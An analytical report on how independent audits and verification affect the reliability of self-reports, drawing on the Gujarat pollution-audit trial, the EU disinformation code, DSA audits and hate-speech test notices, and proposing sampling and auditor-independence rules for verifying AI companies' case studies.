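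Under the existing system, the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could only have made money by skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The table shows the changes.

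| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor's readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

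The engineering colleges' visits were back-checks, meaning second, independent measurements of what an auditor had reported. Auditors knew that back-checks were possible, but the colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. At the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges visit a sample of plants under the ordinary system, to see how honestly auditors had reported there.

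The gap between the auditors' reports and the back-checks was clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from the plants' boilers. Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range.

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. If plants, which knew the audit date in advance, had turned on their filters that morning, honest auditors would have recorded a range of low readings. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Together with fees that didn't cover the cost of sampling, this strongly suggests that auditors were making numbers up. A figure just below the limit was probably the least likely to attract attention.

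Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-checked readings at ordinary plants were within the limits. Auditors reported about 84% within the limits, so they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reformed system reduced this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

These figures allow an estimate of how informative a favourable audit was. If auditors always reported a compliant reading as compliant, and the true rate of compliance was the same under both systems, a favourable reading from an ordinary auditor should have raised a reader's belief that the plant was within the limit from 56% to about 66%. One from a reformed auditor should have raised it to about 91%. The likelihood ratio was about 1.5 under the old system and 8 under the new one. Both audits came from an outside professional, and a reader who saw only the reports could not have told how much they differed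 in reliability.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reformed system than at an ordinary one. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Auditors under the reformed system still misreported some results, putting 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

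Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because every reformed plant got all of them. They thought the changes depended on one another. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could simply keep the extra money, and one who faced back-checks but still needed the plant's business would have a reason to remain lenient. They found some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, exactly when the bonus began.

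The reformed plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed ones, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The overall difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

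Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations, so accurate audits gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up but left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear. When inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

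Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. The trial also lasted only two years, and they warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors, which would bring the original problem back.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in AI, where the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors. In every auditing market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. The Gujarat auditors' behaviour shows that professional qualifications and the threat of being struck off may not be enough to keep auditors honest, though it doesn't prove that AI auditors will invent results, particularly if they have valuable reputations to protect.

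Advance notice is a problem for some checks on AI companies but not for others. A developer that invites inspectors in knows when they are coming, as the managers at Ali Enterprises did. Indicator's upload tests are the closest AI equivalent to Gujarat's unannounced visits, but they only work for products that anyone can use.

A larger difference is the threat of penalties. In Gujarat, better audits reduced pollution because a regulator could read them and shut a plant down. Without such a threat, accurate audits might improve AI companies' reports without changing what the companies do. Publicity could partly replace the regulator, especially for a company whose customers care about safety.

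The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Everyone in Gujarat agreed on how to collect and measure soot, and King and Lenox could use ten years of emissions data from thousands of facilities. They warned that "in many industries, an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible", and AI is currently one of those industries. Even for image labels, which are fairly easy to count, a platform's score depends heavily on which companies' tools the tester uses. There is no agreed unit for measuring the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or acts against its developer's wishes.

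There are also too few leading AI developers for a trial like Gujarat's. If researchers randomly gave three of the accord's six signatories a reformed audit and the other three an ordinary one, a single unusual company could determine the result. They could get a larger sample by randomly assigning auditors to individual products or incidents, but they would still need to agree on what the auditors should measure.

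## What did the EU disinformation code show about platforms' own reports?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all wrote case studies for Partnership on AI, and they have also reported for years under the EU's code against disinformation. The code covers false and misleading content online, including foreign states' attempts to influence the public. Its reporting rules have become much stricter since 2018, and most of the big companies have stayed in it. We can therefore compare what these companies promised when nobody was checking with what they were still willing to promise when audits were approaching.

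### Three stages of the code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, initiated the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Platforms and advertising associations signed it, and the platforms submitted progress reports, which the Commission sometimes criticised. According to EUbusiness' *Facebook not keeping to commitments on disinformation, says EU* (2019), the Commission said that Facebook was not keeping its promises on scrutinising where advertisements appeared. Because the code was voluntary, the Commission could do little more than complain.

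Mündges and Park (2024) explain in *But did they really?* that reviews of the first version found much the same faults. Some commitments were vague and others left gaps. The code had no measurable objectives or performance indicators, and nobody independently verified what the platforms said. One review of measures against false claims about Covid-19 found discrepancies between what platforms said they were doing and what they did.

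A stronger version in 2022 was meant to fix the vagueness. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and most measures came with a written question, a request for figures, or both. One commitment, for example, was to give researchers access to data through an independent body that would vet the researchers. A company that signed up to all of that commitment had to help develop and fund the body, share data through it, and run pilot projects until it existed. The company also had to report how much it had contributed and how many research projects had received data.

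Companies had to use a fixed template, so their answers could be compared. The largest platforms had to report every six months and give figures for individual EU countries. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 was its seventh under the 2022 version of the code, whereas Partnership on AI collected only one case study from each supporter.

The written questions and figures mostly concerned policies and practices. To find out whether these reduced disinformation, the signatories also promised to develop "structural indicators" that would measure its spread on each platform and across the EU. The first set was due within nine months of signing, but the signatories had not delivered it when Mündges and Park published their study in July 2024, more than a year after the deadline. A company had run a pilot in three countries that measured the share of search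 results for disinformation keywords that was false or misleading, but most people see content in personalised feeds rather than through searches.

The third change dealt with the lack of verification. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and to pay for an independent audit every year. In February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the DSA. According to the Commission, from 1 July 2025 auditors must check every year whether these companies keep the commitments they have signed, and the code is a benchmark for judging whether they are doing enough about risk.

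Companies can still decline to join the code or choose which measures to sign, but the code is no longer purely voluntary. A large platform that stays out may have to show that it deals with the risks at least as well in some other way, and a breach of the DSA can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### What 859 pages left out

The first reports under the 2022 version of the code came out in early 2023 and ran to 859 pages. Mündges and Park's team coded the reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X) measure by measure. Two people independently noted whether information was missing and scored each answer as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3). The lead authors settled any disagreements.

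The average score was 1.9. Where a measure called for a written answer, 55% of the answers were incomplete or missing. Where it called for figures, 64% of the answers lacked at least some of the data or used an unsuitable method.

Twitter made these results worse. It scored 1.0, the lowest possible average, and left many sections of its report empty. Without Twitter, the average rose only to 2.0, and the shares with missing information fell to 49% and 58%. The empty sections were an early sign that Twitter would leave the code, which it did that May.

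Other companies reported something other than what was asked. When asked about tools to improve users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and managing screen time. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its warning labels, but gave little evidence. When Google had to list public data that researchers could use to study YouTube, it offered only Google Trends, which shows what people search for. Data on which videos YouTube had removed or recommended would have been much more useful.

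Some of the figures were also doubtful. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta put the share on its platforms at about 5%. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausibly low but did not investigate further, and the companies may have counted different things.

Microsoft's figure for fake followers on LinkedIn was probably too low because it counted each fake account that followed a profile or page only once, even if the account followed many. If 1,000 fake accounts each followed 50 pages, Microsoft would report 1,000 fake followers, but the pages would have gained 50,000 in total.

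The template exposed these problems. Without it, TikTok could have written a long case study about fake accounts that gave no percentage, and nobody could have compared it with Meta's. Researchers could count the blanks in the template, whereas omissions in a narrative usually go unnoticed. Reports under the code were also the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to large platforms for public data under the DSA and how many applications the platforms had approved, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

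The study covers only the first round of reports, and another team might have scored some answers differently. It also tested whether companies had answered the questions, not whether their answers were true, so a company with good records and a poor safety programme could have scored well.

### Good reports and good conduct

A later study by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, tried to assess more directly what companies did. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) examined reports covering January to June 2024 from seven services belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. It focused on eight commitments about helping users, researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers graded each service's report for completeness and detail, and checked its claims against outside sources where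 they could.

The study also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries, who worked in fields such as research, fact-checking and media literacy. They rated the tools and partnerships they knew about. The table shows how many of the eight commitments received each grade for reporting, followed by the experts' ratings of how effective the companies' efforts were.

| Company | High | Partial | Low | Experts: help for users | Experts: help for fact-checkers | Experts: help for researchers |
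|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 4 | 2 | Good | Good | Good |
| Meta | 0 | 6 | 2 | Mixed | Good | Excellent |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 8 | Poor | Poor | Very poor |
| TikTok | 2 | 6 | 0 | Fair | Very poor | Poor |

TikTok's reports got the best grades, with nothing rated low, yet the experts thought poorly of its help for researchers and fact-checkers. Meta's reports were weaker, but the experts rated its help for researchers as excellent. How well a company filled in the template was therefore a poor guide to what people outside it experienced. TikTok's lead in the report grades is also a little uncertain, because its media literacy work is rated high in the study's summary but partial in the chapter on that subject.

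The experts' ratings are weak evidence too, because they rest on small samples. The survey produced 21 valid responses on helping users, 35 on research and 41 on fact-checking. Respondents described 103 tools, agreements and other collaborations, including 63 with Meta, ten with TikTok and one with LinkedIn. Some of the experts may also depend on the platforms they rated, since many fact-checking organisations rely on platform money. This gives those organisations a reason to favour companies that fund them and mark down those that don't.

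Neither method measured whether the companies' efforts had any effect on the public. TikTok came closest to reporting an effect by disclosing how often users cancelled a share after seeing a warning. Google gave large figures for how many people its fact-checking panels had reached but said little about what those people did next. Botan and Meyer found no company that combined full transparency, independent verification and solid evidence of impact.

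### The promises that platforms withdrew

As the Commission prepared to bring the code under the DSA, the companies changed their commitments. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* added up the measures that each of 11 services had signed up to. The total had fallen by 31%, from 855 in 2022 to 586. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that is itself a signatory, later revised a few of the figures, but the overall fall was still 31%.

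That total understates the retreat. More than half of the 586 remaining subscriptions concerned running the code, such as attending its task force or maintaining its website. Without these, the number of subscriptions fell by 44%, from 490 to 273. The table compares the cuts with the scores that Mündges and Park gave the first reports.

| Subject of the measures | Average score for first reports | Subscriptions, 2022 | Subscriptions, 2025 | Change |
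|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for researchers | 1.6 | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Support for fact-checkers | 1.7 | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Keeping ads away from disinformation | 1.9 | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 1.9 | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 1.9 | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Political advertising | 2.2 | 105 | 47 | −55% |

The risk of criticism from an auditor can explain only some of the companies' cuts. Support for researchers and fact-checkers was both poorly reported and heavily cut. But companies kept nearly all the measures on fake accounts and manipulation, even though 94% of those that called for figures had lacked adequate data in the first reports. They also dropped more than half their subscriptions to measures on political advertising, the subject with the best reporting score.

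Google, Microsoft and TikTok justified some of their cuts by saying that the measures on political advertising didn't apply to them, because they had banned or were about to ban such ads. This is a reasonable argument for dropping the rules on labelling political ads but a poor one for dropping all the measures, since a company with a ban still has to decide what counts as political and remove the ads that break its rules. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures anyway. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce their rules, including those on political ads, during Hungary's April 2026 election.

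Google withdrew YouTube and its search engine from every fact-checking measure. It said the measures were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for the two services to reduce disinformation, and that users had other ways to check facts, which it did not list. Yet Botan and Meyer had given Google their highest grade for cooperating with fact-checkers and building their work into its services, so poor performance doesn't obviously explain the withdrawal.

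Fact-checkers saw it differently. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a review by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) of reports for the second half of 2024, says YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking. Botan and Meyer graded YouTube and Google Search together, so a good result for Search could have hidden a bad one for YouTube. Google dropped its fact-checking promise, and EFCSN reported that it had also removed the fact-check summaries from its search results, a feature it considered extremely successful.

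LinkedIn said the fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risk of spreading disinformation. But in its August 2024 risk assessment, it had rated the overall risk from election misinformation and related threats as high, and said it used external fact-checkers to help reduce that risk. It had therefore withdrawn from a commitment covering work it said it was still doing. EFCSN noted that LinkedIn relied on a single fact-checking partner for all of Europe.

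LinkedIn also dropped a commitment on tools that help users see where content came from and how it was edited. It argued that the wording would require it to "develop" such technology rather than adopt someone else's, such as C2PA, but the code names C2PA as an example of a suitable solution. Two months earlier, Partnership on AI had published Microsoft's case study on how LinkedIn shows C2PA information. Microsoft was willing to describe this work in an unaudited case study but not to commit LinkedIn to it under the code, where it would be audited. Indicator's March 2026 audit confirmed that LinkedIn continued the work anyway.

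Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures but warned that it might review them. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. TikTok kept some of the measures on condition that similar services did the same. Every company withdrew from the commitment to set up and fund an independent body for vetting researchers, although EDMO had already begun work on one.

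### Were the earlier promises empty?

The simplest explanation is that companies signed many measures in 2022 because signing had few consequences for them, and dropped those they didn't expect to keep once auditors were going to check them. EFCSN took roughly this view, saying that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years and were now officially abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. In the longer report, EFCSN (2025) argued that a platform should either sign and implement the fact-checking commitments or give up the code's legal protection. EFCSN's members have a financial interest in those commitments, but the poor scores for the first reports support at least part of its criticism.

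Fear of auditors could also put off a company that intended to keep its promises. LinkedIn complained of "auditing challenges" and said that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. A company might reasonably run a media literacy campaign but not want an auditor to decide whether it was good enough. Democracy Reporting International found this objection unconvincing, because the code's measures are often more specific than the DSA, and companies that leave the code still face DSA audits of how they handle disinformation.

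Some of the cuts might have happened even if nobody had planned to audit the code. President Trump had just returned to office, and Democracy Reporting International expected his administration to push for weaker regulation of technology companies. Meta made its announcement about fact-checking at the same time.

The retreat at least made the remaining promises better evidence of what companies intended to do. Companies signed up to measures in 2022 when nobody was going to check, but by 2025 they kept only those they were prepared to let an auditor examine, possibly with a regulator reading the result. The same may be true of AI frameworks, where companies have so far signed most of their commitments without expecting an audit.

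Under Measure 1.5, signatories give outside auditors access to confirm the accuracy of their reports on advertising and disinformation. Microsoft's advertising business withdrew from the measure in January 2025, and TikTok stated in its March 2026 report that it had not subscribed to it. Both remained subject to audits of the commitments they did sign, but those audits are a less direct check on their figures.

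### What auditors examined under the law

Auditors had completed two rounds of audits under the DSA before they began auditing compliance with the disinformation code. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system there. In the first round, in 2024, the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 platforms and search engines.

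In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed the conclusions of all 19 audits on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. These duties matter most for disinformation, but the law sets no clear standard for meeting them. Auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process, linked each risk to some response and kept its paperwork in order.

Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. An auditor could have checked whether any of the year's launches needed an assessment. At least three auditors instead recommended clearer internal rules on when to conduct one, which a company can adopt without changing any of its features.

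Audits were uneven even when the duty was narrower. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on how they let influencers disclose paid promotion. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and some checked much more rigorously than others. These differences were not visible from the verdicts alone.

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion, whereas the Global Network Initiative has never announced a negative conclusion. Many of the problems were small but real. Meta (2024) listed five findings against Facebook and Instagram. One was that its ad library didn't explain well enough why it had removed some ads, and another was that Facebook Dating users couldn't opt out of recommendations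 based on their activity. Meta said it had already fixed both.

Auditors were least useful on the subjects that worried regulators most. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold their opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating a platform over the same duty. The group reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thought auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. In the first round, auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress withheld opinions on the risk duties.

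X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this advice. It concluded that X had failed some of its risk duties, even though the Commission was investigating the company. No other auditor in that round reached a negative conclusion on those duties. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce it. X also treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach purely as a safeguard. FTI objected that leaving the posts up might create risks too.

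X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules in other fields require it, because an auditor who stays too long can become too close to the client. Nobody has shown that X hired BDO to avoid criticism. But after FTI's critical opinion, BDO gave no opinion, and other auditors could see that FTI had lost the client. AliExpress was the only other platform from the first round to change auditors.

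The overall results can also look better when auditors withhold opinions. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, who work for KPMG, report that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% in the second round, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG (2026) called this a "steady improvement", though it acknowledged that the Commission's investigations limited what auditors could conclude. The percentages appear to leave out cases in which an auditor reached no conclusion, since the negative and positive shares add up to 100% with the one remaining category, positive opinions with comments.

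Suppose auditors give 100 opinions in the first year, 11 of them negative. The next year nothing changes at the companies, but auditors withhold five negative opinions because of investigations. Now six of their 95 opinions are negative, so the negative share falls from 11% to about 6%. The real companies may well have improved between the two rounds, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

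On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can contest the finding. If it stands, it will mean that Meta publicly described the same problem year after year without taking adequate steps to fix it.

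### The first audits to cover the code

The third round of audits, for 2025–26, is the first to include the disinformation code, and its reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the new audits and risk assessments on 1 December, before companies had published all of them. No overall comparison of signatories' performance on the code seems to be available yet. Scott and Jahangir cautioned that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

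In the new risk assessments, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Some of the other roughly 23 million labels presumably came from creators who used TikTok's disclosure toggle. The 75.7 million figure is a much more specific claim about practice than anything in Partnership on AI's account of TikTok's case. But it was unclear whether the figure covered all the synthetic content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all of its AI videos if it hosted 80 million that year, but only about a fifth if it hosted 400 million.

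The new round also shows that a company can keep an auditor that criticizes it. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and judged it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit gave the public a clear independent opinion, but Pornhub still refused to verify ages across its site.

Auditors examine only the measures that a company has signed, so readers of the first results for the disinformation code will need to account for the measures that companies dropped. A company that signed 100 measures in 2022 and met 60 of them would score 60%. If it withdrew in 2025 from 35 of the 40 it was failing, its score would rise to 92% (60 of 65) without any change in its conduct.

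Auditors could leave a further gap by withholding opinions. In 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta that covered disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts, which the code also covers. An auditor who followed the industry group's advice might decline to judge Meta on some of the most important measures.

### Test notices under the hate speech code

Outside organisations check platforms' conduct more directly under another EU code, on illegal hate speech. The companies signed the original version in 2016, and a revised version became part of the DSA framework in 2025. The organisations look for posts that they believe break hate speech laws, report them to the platform, and record whether it removes them and how long it takes. These tests measure what platforms do without relying on the companies' own reports.

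Suppose a platform says it reviews 90% of reported posts within a day, but outside groups send it 400 notices and find that it reviews only 60% in that time. Chance would usually move a result from 400 notices by no more than about five percentage points, so the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. The company would have to explain it, and could argue that the groups had reported unusually difficult posts.

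This method measures how a platform responds to complaints, which is weak evidence of how much hate speech users see. The groups choose which posts to report, and some posts they consider illegal may be lawful. A platform that recognises the groups might also handle their notices faster than those from ordinary users, much as the managers at Ali Enterprises set out fire extinguishers when auditors came.

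In April 2026 the European Commission published the first results under the revised code. They combined data from the outside monitors with the companies' own assessments. Having both is useful if readers can see where the two differ. But the results weren't comparable with earlier rounds, which makes it harder to tell whether companies became slower or faster after the code gained legal force.

Auditors also began examining this code earlier than the disinformation code. Gjorgjiev and colleagues found that five of its seven largest signatories had included results for it in their 2025 audits. TikTok had not yet included any, and X did not report on the individual commitments.

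Test notices suit the hate speech code partly because it concerns illegal content, and a platform either removes a reported post or doesn't. Most disinformation is legal, and a platform may label it, reduce its reach or leave it alone. Outsiders can still measure how platforms treat it. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, used the same method in two rounds of measurement and concluded that major platforms' tolerance of misleading content was a persistent result of how they were designed and run. On most platforms, accounts that repeatedly shared misleading content gained followers at about the same rate as credible accounts. On X, which had left the code in 2023, they gained followers about 3.5 times as fast as credible accounts. This doesn't prove that the code restrained the other platforms, because X also changed its owner and many of its policies. The signatories' own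 indicators were supposed to make this sort of comparison possible.

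## What verification would make AI case studies informative?

A check makes a company's case study more informative only if a company that broke its promise would probably fail the check. An audit that a company can pass by writing down its procedures adds little to what the company says about itself. The check also has to fit the type of claim, which may be about policy, practice, change or effect.

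### A check for each claim

| Claim | Suitable check | What the checker needs | Evidence against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Read the rule and ask the staff who apply it to explain it | Dated copies of the rule | Staff have never heard of it |
| Practice | Draw cases at random from the company's log | The full log, and records made at the time | Staff ignored the rule in many cases |
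| Change | Compare with the company's practice before it joined, and with companies that never joined | A dated baseline and the same measurement elsewhere | The others improved just as much |
| Effect | Measure the result outside the company | Access to users or the public | People do the same with or without the safeguard |

The policy check takes the least work. Its main weakness is that companies can edit their web pages after reporting on them, so the checker should save a copy of each rule on the day of the report.

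A framework could make claims of change much easier to test by asking each company, on the day it joins, to list what it already does and what its managers have already approved. Later reports could then count something as a change only if it was not on that list. Under this rule, Adobe could not have listed an initiative from 2019 as progress under a 2024 accord. A company might leave some plans off the list to claim them later, but a checker could look for dated documents showing when managers approved them.

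To estimate what companies would have done without the framework, the checker needs data from companies that didn't join, as well as the baseline. The organisers of a popular framework could create a fair comparison by randomly assigning applicants to join now or a year later. Suppose 40 companies apply and 20 start now. If companies' labelling rates typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, this comparison would probably detect a 20-point rise but miss a 5-point rise.

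The effects of labels are easier to study because there are far more viewers than companies. Suppose half of viewers mistake a company's unlabelled AI images for photographs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%, a researcher would need to show labelled images to about 1,600 people and unlabelled ones to another 1,600. The researcher should also test whether seeing labels on some images makes people trust unlabelled ones too much, as Google warned it might.

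### How many cases are enough?

Claims about practice need the most checking, and the number of cases checked matters as much as who picks them. Suppose a company follows its rule in 60% of its decisions. If it chooses one case to write about, that case will show it following the rule. If an outsider draws five cases at random, all five will show this only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

The table gives the chance that every case in a random sample looks good.

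| Cases drawn | Company follows its rule 60% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | Almost zero | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 5% |

Five cases are enough to tell a careless company from a careful one. A company whose cases are good 95% of the time is about ten times as likely to produce five good cases out of five as one whose cases are good 60% of the time. A reader who initially considered the two equally likely should then be about 91% sure that the company is the careful one.

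Finding less common failures takes many more cases. If a company breaks its rule in 5% of decisions, a checker needs 59 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A checker who looked at only eight, the usual number in a Global Network Initiative assessment, would see no failures about two times in three. If the company breaks its rule in 1% of decisions, the checker needs 299 cases. A clean sample of 59 therefore shows only that a company probably fails less than 5% of the time.

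Random sampling is nearly useless for finding very rare disasters. If an AI model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a checker who reads 300 records will almost certainly miss it. Automated searches of all the records, deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and protection for employees who report problems are more promising. Sampling is unnecessary when there are only a few cases. If a broadcaster considered disguising someone with AI four times last year, the checker can read all four cases.

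The arithmetic also works only if the log contains every decision. Outsiders can test this with cases they already know about. If campaigners know of 20 complaints to a company and find only 15 in its log, the company may be failing to record about a quarter of complaints. The checker should draw the sample after the reporting period ends, so that staff can't take extra care with the decisions that will be checked. The checker should also contact some of the people who complained to find out whether the records are accurate.

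The report should still include cases that outsiders suggest, since campaigners may know about a serious failure that a random draw would miss. But it should count them separately from the randomly drawn cases, because a company whose critics picked its ten worst decisions would look terrible even if it handled nearly everything else well.

### A model report

A report that let readers use this evidence would include:

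- answers to questions that the framework fixed before the period began;
- cases that an outsider drew, with any that the company added marked as its own choice;
- counts with denominators, such as "83 of 100 complaints" instead of "most complaints";
- failures and reversed decisions, with a signed statement that the company knows of no others of the same kind;
- what the company has done, kept apart from what it is testing or planning;
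- every redaction, with the reason for it and whether the checker saw the missing material;
- a date for the next report, which must return to the problems in this one.

The signed statement is the most important safeguard against selective disclosure. A company that leaves out a failure today usually says nothing false. If it had to sign a statement that it had listed every failure it knew of, the omission would make that statement false. Milgrom's salesman disclosed everything partly because buyers could verify such a statement, and a checker with access to internal records could sometimes verify it for readers of case studies.

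*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors register their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they know the results. Otherwise a company or auditor can choose whichever measure looks best.

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that a company might publish now:

> We are committed to responsible synthetic media. When a user reported a misleading image of a local politician, our safety team reviewed it within hours and removed it. The framework has guided our approach, and we continue to strengthen our processes as we bring labels to our business customers.

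The same company could write this instead:

> Since March 2024, our rule has been to review every complaint about a deceptive image within 24 hours. We received 4,200 complaints between January and June 2026. In July, an auditor whom we did not choose drew 100 of them at random. We had reviewed 83 on time. Eleven of the 17 late reviews involved complaints made at weekends, when nobody was on duty. We reversed our first decision in six of the 100 cases. In a sample from the same months of 2025, before we joined the framework, we had reviewed 71 of 100 on time. We hired four more reviewers in late 2025, but our managers had approved the hiring before we joined. Images made through our business service, 38% of our total, still carry no label. We plan to add one by 31 March 2027. We have removed two complainants' names to protect them; the auditor saw both. We have not measured whether faster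 reviews reduce the number of people deceived. We know of no other failures to apply this rule. Our next report is due on 31 January 2027.

A reader of the second version can estimate that the company reviewed between about 75% and 89% of complaints on time. The rise from 71 to 83 is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The framework probably contributed little to the rise, since managers approved the extra reviewers before the company joined. A reader could draw none of these conclusions from the first version, which also omits the fact that more than a third of the company's images have no label.

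The second version is also much less flattering. If only one company wrote like this, careless readers might think the company was worse than its rivals. A framework should therefore require every signatory to answer the same questions in the same format, so that a company doesn't suffer for being the first to give numbers.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the checker

A company that chooses, pays and can replace its auditor has three ways to encourage a lenient report. The Gujarat trial greatly reduced false reporting by stopping plants from choosing or paying their auditors and by checking the auditors' readings. The power to replace an auditor matters too, since X was able to replace the one that had criticised it.

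Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's pay never depend on its findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards systems in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly. They also note that other professions often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to apply to auditors of the most advanced AI, because an evaluator that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord would get an average of 17% of its income from each.

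Signatories could pay into a common fund according to their size, and a separate body could assign each company an auditor at random from a qualified pool, for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The company could ask for a replacement if the auditor leaked secrets or proved incompetent, but would have to publish its reasons and let the auditor reply. The organisation that runs the framework shouldn't make these decisions alone, because it also wants the framework to look successful. Partnership on AI's generous summaries of its supporters' cases illustrate this risk.

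A lottery works only if the pool contains enough competent auditors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers accounting firms, AI evaluators, law firms, security specialists and others. The large accounting firms know how to examine a company's records but may not know whether a test of a dangerous capability is any good. AI evaluators probably have the opposite weakness. For a more ambitious review, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an AI evaluator.

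An auditor needs access to material the company didn't select. Brundage and colleagues propose drawing random samples from logs, protecting employees who report concerns, and comparing public documents with private ones. METR's review of Anthropic showed that this comparison can be particularly revealing.

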